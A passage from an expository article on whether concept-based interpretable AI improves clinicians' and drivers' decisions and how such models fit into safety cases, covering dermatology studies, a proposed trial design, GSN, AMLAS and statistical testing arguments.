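The agreement figures may explain why accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was right about 81% of the images, as in its own test, the clinicians accepted about 80% of its correct diagnoses without the explanation and 82% with it. For every 100 images, they accepted about 1.5 more correct diagnoses with the explanation, but also 0.9 more wrong ones. This account is rough, because the increase in accepted wrong diagnoses could be due to chance. Still, the explanation looks more like the persuasive one in the invented example than the informative one.

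The display also showed when the AI was uncertain, but the clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions of magnified skin images gained most from the explanations. Accuracy fell most among those who rarely used such images, perhaps because people can't check for a grey pattern unless they can recognise one.

### A second dermatology study with eye tracking

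The same group got a better result in a second experiment. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with its explanation too. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gain amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

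The explanations may have helped this time because the new model was more accurate and displayed only the sign it was most confident about, or because participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after every image. But all participants saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, so a second look may also have helped. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In cases where the AI was wrong, they found no significant difference between the two phases.

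The new model also has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so the signs need not determine the diagnosis. In the first study the signs did determine the diagnosis, but the explanations had no clear effect on accuracy. Usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests because a sign can help a dermatologist by drawing attention to part of a mole, even if the network did not use that sign.

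### How little is known about correcting concepts

In both of these experiments, clinicians could read the signs but could not correct one and see a new diagnosis. Software made the corrections to the knee, lung and breast models described earlier by inserting recorded findings. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, includes only six studies of concept-based explanations. In one, interactive concept explanations were used by seven radiologists, far too few to measure how often corrections prevent a wrong diagnosis.

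The review rates only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. As in the first dermatology study, most of the gain came from the prediction, and the extra 0.8 points with the heat map could be due to chance.

In randomised trials, clinicians with AI found more cancers and more adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to a language model did not reason measurably better, although the model alone outperformed them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, hypothesises that some AI assistance works better because its output is easier to check. A doctor can check a flagged spot on a scan quickly, whereas checking a fluent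 diagnosis may take nearly as much work as making one. The diagnosis trial did not test this explanation.

If this is right, a concept should help when it is easier to check than the diagnosis. A radiologist can recheck the margin of a breast lump in a few seconds, but a subtle sign that only specialists can recognise would save a general practitioner little work.

### The argument that explanations give false reassurance

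In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to make AI decisions about individual patients transparent or protect them from bias. They preferred thorough testing on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere.

Chanda and colleagues describe how the false reassurance can arise. A heat map highlights the lower left of a mole, where the dermatologist finds a real sign of melanoma and assumes that the network used it. But the network may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. In that case, the dermatologist has supplied the reason and feels surer of the diagnosis without better evidence for it. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes another group of critics, Babic and colleagues, who call the result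 "ersatz understanding".

These objections mainly concern post-hoc explanations. Chanda and colleagues agree that testing is important, but respond by building a model that labels the sign it detected, so the dermatologist does not have to guess. Although this answers the mole example well, the danger remains, because a leaking concept can also reassure people, perhaps more than a coloured patch does.

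Some philosophers defend post-hoc methods too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) argues that such explanations are valuable even though they only approximate what a black box does. An approximation could improve decisions, and experiments can test whether it does. Jabbour and colleagues' results with the standard model weakly suggest that it can, but heat maps gave little protection against bad advice from the biased models.

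Researchers also disagree about whether doctors need an explanation for each patient. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024) describes a review of this question. Testing can show a hospital that a model is wrong for 5% of patients, but its doctors still won't know which patients those are. An explanation is useful if it helps them find out, but so far the evidence that it does is weak.

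### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

On the test track, the Concept-Wrapper Network's display helped one safety driver correct wrong ideas about why the car stopped. The team also ran online studies with non-experts. In an early study of 120 participants, reported in the 2024 preprint, mean agreement with the driver's wrong belief was 3.37 when participants saw the concepts and 5.46 when they did not.

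The final version, published in *Nature* in September 2026, includes larger online studies. According to MIT News, these used real driving situations from Las Vegas, and the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of how the car would behave.

Predicting the car's behaviour is a better measure than trust, because a prediction can be checked against what the car does. But it tests understanding rather than crash avoidance, since online participants don't have to watch the road or stop a car. A driver who correctly expects the car to fail to detect a cyclist still has to brake in time, and one who has learned to distrust the car may take over when it was about to do the right thing. The classifier also makes mistakes, so it would be useful to know how well people predict the car's behaviour when the displayed concept is wrong.

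According to The Rundown, the team's project page calls the system a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and the page says displays in production cars must not distract the driver.

### What an explanation costs a driver

*Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who is about to cross. An explanation is redundant and adds mental load if the driver has seen the pedestrian, but could be critical for safety if the driver has not.

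In a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, drivers preferred explanations only in critical situations. Avetisyan and colleagues (2025) found that explaining what detected objects mean for the car's behaviour produced the most trust but also increased mental workload. Rakotonirainy and colleagues propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining mainly what the driver has missed. Their framework is preliminary, and they still plan to test explanations on people during a continuous automated drive.

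In the second dermatology study, the dermatologists' eyes paused on about 2.5 more points per image with explanations when they agreed with the AI, and 3.1 more when they disagreed. Each pause lasted 0.31 seconds on average, so the explanations added roughly 0.8 to 1 second of looking. That is trivial in a clinic, but a car at 100 km/h travels 21 to 27 metres in that time. A dashboard would show something different from a skin image, so the comparison only illustrates the scale of the problem.

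The driver may also not be looking at the display. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking down before the collision. She needed an alarm early enough to act on, because a silent list of concepts would not have made her look up. Engineers who read the log afterwards don't face that time limit, so evidence that displaying concepts distracts drivers is not an argument against recording them.

### A study that could settle the question

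For medicine, researchers could use stored images of moles with confirmed diagnoses, and a concept bottleneck model that has already passed tests for leakage. They would randomly assign each clinician to one of four groups:

| Group | What the clinician sees | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | The AI's diagnosis | Shows the effect of the answer itself |
| Readable concepts | The diagnosis and the concepts that produced it | Shows whether reading concepts helps |
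| Editable concepts | The same, with the option to correct a concept and see the new diagnosis | Shows whether corrections add anything |
| Sham concepts | The diagnosis and concepts from another patient with the same AI diagnosis | Shows whether any plausible reasons would have the same effect |

Using separate groups means that no participant judges the same image twice. Including a sham group is safe because no real patient's treatment depends on the answers, though the researchers should tell participants about the sham afterwards.

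Each clinician would diagnose 50 cases, 10 of which the AI gets wrong. In five of those 10, at least one concept would be wrong, so a clinician could find and correct it. In the other five, every concept would be right but the diagnosis would still be wrong. The concepts can hardly help with these errors and might make them harder to notice. An average over all 10 cases would hide this difference between the two kinds of error.

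The main measures would be how often clinicians reject the AI's wrong outputs and how often they accept its right ones. The researchers should also record missed melanomas, unnecessary referrals and the time per case. Trust could be a secondary measure.

Such a study needs many participants because wrong outputs are the minority. In the first dermatology study, clinicians rejected about 37% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they saw no explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 47%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs:

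n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.10² ≈ 378 judgements of wrong outputs

One clinician's ten judgements are likely to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.1, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 718. That requires 72 clinicians per group, or 288 in all. Allowing for several comparisons, and for clinicians seeing the same images, would raise these numbers further.

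Clinicians should be tested on their normal screens. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students used personal devices and saw each examination's images one at a time. Their accuracy was lower than expected, which makes the results harder to apply to a hospital.

If clinicians who could read or edit the concepts rejected more wrong outputs than both the output-only and sham groups, without rejecting more of the correct ones, the concepts would have improved their decisions. If the sham group did as well as the concept groups, the benefit would probably come from being prompted to look again, which a hospital could arrange without a concept model. A trial in ordinary clinics would still be needed, because most moles there are harmless.

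The equivalent study for driving would use a simulator in which the planner sometimes fails. Researchers would randomly assign drivers to have no display, a simple alarm or a concept display. In some scenes the planner would fail, in some it would correctly handle a situation that looked dangerous, and in some the displayed concept would be wrong. Drivers would have a second task in half of the scenes, so that they sometimes missed the hazard. Researchers would record collisions, late and unnecessary takeovers, and time spent looking away from the road. The alarm group matters most, because if a beep prevented as many collisions as the concepts did, drivers would not need to read the concepts.

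## What a safety case can and cannot take from an interpretable model

Even if readable concepts don't help people make better decisions, a developer may want to use them as evidence that a system is safe. Whether they are good evidence depends on the claim. For instance, accurate concepts could help explain why a car failed to detect a pedestrian, but they don't show how often it will fail to detect one.

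### Drawing the argument

A reviewer can easily overlook an unsupported claim in a long written report, so many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation, which developers can use for any kind of argument. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution points to the evidence. The developer also records each claim's context, the assumptions behind it, and the justification for the chosen approach. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) used GSN long before engineers applied it to machine learning.

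SCSC lists "leaps of faith" among the common errors in these diagrams. A developer would make one by inferring "the car is safe" directly from "the model predicts its concepts accurately". The 2021 version of the standard also lets reviewers add counter-arguments, so an objection can appear next to the claim it disputes.

A safety argument can be wrong even if its diagram is complete. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective facts. An argument fails this test if the developer supports a claim about a model's concepts with labels that nobody has checked.

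### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN is a way to write an argument down, and the developer still has to produce the evidence. A widely used method for machine-learning components is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The developer decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, taking account of other parts and people that could catch its errors.
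2. **Safety requirements.** The developer turns these into something measurable. For example, the box that a detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than necessary.
3. **Data management.** The developer specifies and collects separate data for training, internal tests and final verification.
4. **Model learning.** The developer trains and tests the model and records the reasons for each design choice.
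5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The developer builds the model into the system, tests the two together, and plans how the system will detect and tolerate errors.

Each stage produces one part of the GSN argument. If a later stage reveals a problem, the developer goes back to an earlier one.

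AMLAS treats interpretability as a property that people may need to check during verification, but it does not require an interpretable model. For the eye-scan system described earlier, Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing whether clinicians can read the tissue maps by showing them the maps without the diagnoses. That would be a good test of readability, but clinicians could read every map correctly even if the referral network made no use of most of what the maps show.

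Developers have applied AMLAS in both fields. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) works through an object detector for driving and reports uses in healthcare and aerospace. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations specific to medicine. But AMLAS mainly covers classifiers trained on labelled examples before deployment, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than an end-to-end driving model. Researchers have begun to fill this gap. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), for example, provides reusable argument structures for models that combine vision, language and driving.

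### A sample argument for a car at pedestrian crossings

Suppose a self-driving car in a city uses a concept model to detect pedestrians at crossings. The model's concepts include "person on the crossing", "person waiting at the kerb" and "view of the kerb blocked". The following safety argument is much shorter than a real one, and its detection requirement comes from an example in AMLAS.

| GSN element | Statement | Main evidence | What the concepts add |
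|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The car gives way safely at marked crossings | Goals 2 to 5 | |
| Context | City streets in daylight | | |
| Assumption | The hazard analysis found every way the detector could contribute to a collision | | |
| Strategy | Argue separately about specification, testing, operation and incidents | | |
| Goal 2 | The specification covers everyone the car must give way to | Hazard analysis | **Fuller specification:** a definition and a minimum recall for each concept |
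| Goal 3 | From 50 metres away, the detector identifies people on or near the crossing | Tests on unseen data | **Failure analysis:** which concept was wrong when the detector missed someone |
| Goal 4 | The car stays safe when the detector is wrong | Track tests of a separate emergency brake | **Run-time checks:** slow down if the concepts contradict one another |
| Goal 5 | The company finds and corrects faults in service | Incident reports | **Incident investigation:** a log of the concepts before each incident |

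The concepts contribute to four of the five goals, but none of those goals depends on them alone. The run-time checks can also track a concept over time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car should ignore a gap of a few frames in its detection of a pedestrian, because people do not vanish. The same rule could apply if the value of the concept "person waiting at the kerb" briefly dropped to zero.

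Costa de Araujo and colleagues used a similar structure for their traffic-sign classifier. The five supporting claims cover specification, data, design, measured performance and operation, and they say concepts contribute to all of these except data. They want to close the "semantic gap" between what engineers intend a system to do and what they specify. A list of concepts narrows that gap for signs. However, they acknowledge that the concept predictor can still be considered a black box, so an engineer can see that the model missed a symbol but not how it detects symbols.

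The developer also has to show that the concepts determine the car's behaviour. This requires a further goal in the safety case, supported by tests for leakage and reasoning shortcuts. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument structure for the claim that a model is interpretable enough.

### A sample argument for an eye-referral aid

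The medical example is a diagnostic aid that bases its referral advice on a tissue map, like the eye-scan system.

| GSN element | Statement | Main evidence | What the concepts add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The aid does not delay treatment of urgent cases | Goals 2 to 5 | |
| Context | Adults at one hospital, scanned on two named machines | | |
| Assumption | A clinician examines every scan before deciding | | |
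| Strategy | Argue about the aid first, then about its use | | |
| Goal 2 | The map can show every sign that calls for urgent referral | Review by eye specialists | **Fuller specification:** written definitions of the tissues and signs |
| Goal 3 | The aid recognises urgent cases on both machines | Tests on patients with known outcomes | **Failure analysis:** whether the map or the recommendation was wrong |
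| Goal 4 | Clinicians notice when the aid is wrong | A six-month trial in which clinicians make the decisions | **Run-time checks:** a warning if several copies of the network produce different maps |
| Goal 5 | The hospital notices if performance declines | Follow-up of patients, including those it sent home | **Incident investigation:** the saved map for each missed case |

For Goal 3, average accuracy is not enough, because sending an urgent patient home is worse than referring a routine patient too soon. Hawkins and colleagues report that in the eye-scan test, the system rated urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. A reviewer should look at the count of urgent cases rated as routine before the overall error rate.

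The assumption about clinicians may be the weakest part of this argument. Under AMLAS, developers can set a less demanding requirement for the aid if a person checks its output, but they should account for people's tendency to rely on automation. In the first dermatology study, clinicians accepted most of the AI's wrong diagnoses, with or without an explanation. A developer who counts on clinicians to catch errors therefore needs to measure how many they catch.

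### Rare situations and the rule of three

Concepts can help a developer find gaps in the data. If no test image shows both a person on the crossing and a blocked view of the kerb, the model has not been tested on that combination. But 20 yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and no realistic data set will include them all. High recall in common situations is little evidence about recall in rare or untested ones.

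The most direct evidence about rare failures is a count of how often they happen in use. Suppose they occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is:

P(no event) = e^(−λn)

This probability is 5% when λn is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, n event-free kilometres would therefore occur less than 5% of the time, so a developer with that record can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies when n counts patients instead of kilometres.

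*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. The table uses a rounded figure of 10 and an assumed rate of one urgent case per ten eye patients.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Event-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| Fatal accidents below the US rate | 483 million km |
| Below half that rate | 966 million km |
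| Below a tenth of that rate | 4.8 billion km |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 urgent patients missed | 300 urgent patients, or 3,000 in all |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 missed | 3,000 urgent patients, or 30,000 in all |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 missed | 30,000 urgent patients, or 300,000 in all |

A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would need 48 years to support even the weakest driving claim. A good system could also fail the test by bad luck. A car with half the human rate of fatal accidents would have only a 22% chance of driving 483 million km without one. After one such accident, the developer would need about 763 million km in total to support the same claim.

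The calculation is valid only if the test conditions match real use. A hospital also has to follow up the patients it sends home, or it will count missed cases as successes.

Developers can justify a shorter test if they already have good reason to think the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider this kind of prior confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's rate of fatal accidents is practically zero, and think there is a 10% chance that it equals the human rate. By Bayes' rule, they would be 95% sure of the near-zero rate after about 120 million event-free kilometres. If they began only 50% sure, they would need 474 million, almost as much as without any prior confidence. Concept evidence could therefore greatly reduce testing, but only if it helped to justify very high initial confidence. There is no agreed way to convert a good result on a leakage test into a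 percentage for that confidence.

Simulation can produce dangerous situations much faster than driving can, but developers have to show that the simulator resembles the real world. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often handle sensor noise, such as reflections in lidar data, poorly. The ITF adds that manufacturers may design cars to pass known scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising those scenarios. Even a randomised test usually varies only the elements that somebody thought to include.

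### Unfamiliar inputs and hazards without a name

When an input differs from the training data, the model may get the concepts wrong. The eye-scan system made far more errors on a new type of scanner because it mislabelled the tissue. A person comparing the tissue map with the scan might have noticed this, but software that checks only whether the concepts are consistent with each other could miss it. For example, a car in heavy snow might wrongly report an empty crossing and a clear view of the kerb, and the software would find no inconsistency.

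A monitor can compare new inputs with the training data or check directly for a specific condition. In one AMLAS example, a car designed for daylight measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. This works because darkness is a known danger and easy to measure. A general test for unfamiliar images, however, may flag a harmless new advertisement and miss a small patch of dirt that hides a pedestrian.

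Engineers can also prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not alter a network's output. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof covering only tiny changes in pixel values shows little about how the network will perform in rain.

A safety case could account for this kind of uncertainty while the system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses subjective logic, which represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. If a monitor reports unfamiliar conditions, the system can lower the confidence assigned to the affected claim. This still depends on the monitor detecting the change.

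Some hazards are not on the concept list. If nobody included standing water, a car could identify every listed concept correctly and still drive into a flooded underpass. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that disasters occur when people dismiss something unprecedented because it does not fit their existing categories. A fixed concept list could encourage that mistake by making the description of a scene look complete.

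Monitoring in service can reveal hazards that have no named concept in the model, because crashes and missed diseases can be recorded without one. ITF recommends mandatory reporting of safety-relevant incidents, including disengagements of the automated system during tests, along with the distances driven and the conditions. Without the distances, nobody can tell whether ten incidents are many or few. But monitoring often reveals a hazard only after it has put people at risk. A hospital may also never learn that it missed a patient's disease if another hospital found it.

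### Failures between components

A system can fail even when each part meets its own specification. In the Concept-Wrapper Network's cyclist test, perception detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. Testing only the perception concepts would not have revealed this problem.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so a developer also needs an argument about the complete system. York's method for this, SACE, has eight stages. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS and covering the system in its environment. Tests of the integrated system can expose mismatches between components, but only in the scenarios engineers choose.

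An independent backup, such as a separate emergency brake, can limit the harm from faults that nobody found. Suppose the main system fails in 1 of every 1,000 hazardous situations and the backup in 1 of every 100. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 100,000. But if a tenth of the main system's failures happen in fog that also blinds the backup, both fail in about 1 of every 9,200:

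0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

The shared weakness makes a double failure about eleven times as likely. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the backup a different type of sensor and different software. In medicine, a second reader is less independent if they see the aid's recommendation first.

### Updates and auditors without access

The results of concept tests apply only to the model version the developer tested. After retraining, the concept "person waiting at the kerb" may have the same name but respond to something else. AMLAS therefore requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and they would also have to repeat the tests for leakage and reasoning shortcuts.

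Updates weaken the statistical evidence too. A fleet that drives 100 million km between updates will never reach 483 million km on a single version. The developer can count earlier driving only by arguing that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Identical results on a fixed set of concept tests would support that argument, but the update might have introduced a fault those tests do not cover.

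A shadow deployment can help by running the new model in real conditions while the old one stays in control, so that engineers can examine cases where the models' outputs differ. This shows fairly well what the new model would have recommended in a clinic, but it is less informative on the road, because the old model's driving determines what happens next. If the new model would have braked earlier, engineers cannot observe how the driver behind would have reacted.

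An outside auditor may have no access to any version of the model, as happened with several skin-cancer classifiers. An auditor who can see only the displayed concepts can compare them with the scene, but cannot swap concept values inside the model to test whether they determine the output. By the UL 4600 test, such an auditor could confirm that every claim has some evidence but could not fully check that evidence.

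The auditor can still test the finished product and examine its incident record. Both provide better evidence that the system behaves safely than that its explanations are faithful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want developers to provide software interfaces through which the people responsible for a system's risks can obtain assurance evidence and add their own checks. A company would still decide what those interfaces expose unless a regulator specified it.

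### How much assurance researchers value interpretability

ITF's recommendation of explainable models comes closest to treating interpretability as necessary. Its case is strongest for incident investigation, since a company that cannot find the cause of a crash will struggle to show that it has removed that cause. But replaying the scene and retesting the repaired system can provide some of the same assurance without a readable model.

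Other researchers consider interpretability useful but insufficient. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reaches this conclusion after mapping where explanation methods can contribute to a safety argument. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability part of the health service's existing safety work. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, calls interpretability one way to provide assurance, and notes that some projects need it to explain an accident afterwards, while others can't tolerate an accident and need it to predict the model's behaviour. A concept log may be adequate for explaining an accident but useless for predicting what the model will do.

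Bloomfield and Rushby think developers can largely do without interpretable models. They treat AI components in systems such as self-driving cars as untrusted black boxes and want other parts of the system to check or guard them while they run. They think attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy are "intrinsically difficult" and usually provide little credible assurance. In their longer report, they also conclude that the concepts a network learns still fall short of the understanding that assurance requires.

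Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best when checking an output is much simpler than producing it. A car's backup system, or guard, can brake for a solid object ahead without identifying it. A melanoma diagnosis has no equally simple check, because checking it takes much the same skill as making it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings. The developer then has to show that the guard is reliable, and readable concepts could be part of that evidence.

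Even without a readable model, a safety case still depends on people understanding the system. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that testing is not enough and that engineers must know how the whole system works and how it fails. Bloomfield worries that safety cases are becoming documents that nobody really understands, especially as software begins to write them. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. Familiar concept names could make this overconfidence worse, because a reviewer who reads "person waiting at the kerb" may feel no need to ask what the network responds to.

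Bloomfield proposes that each person involved in a safety decision write a statement of what they understand, which others can challenge. For the car at the crossing, a reviewer could write down how they expect the car to behave if "view of the kerb blocked" changes from 0 to 1, and the engineers could then test that prediction.
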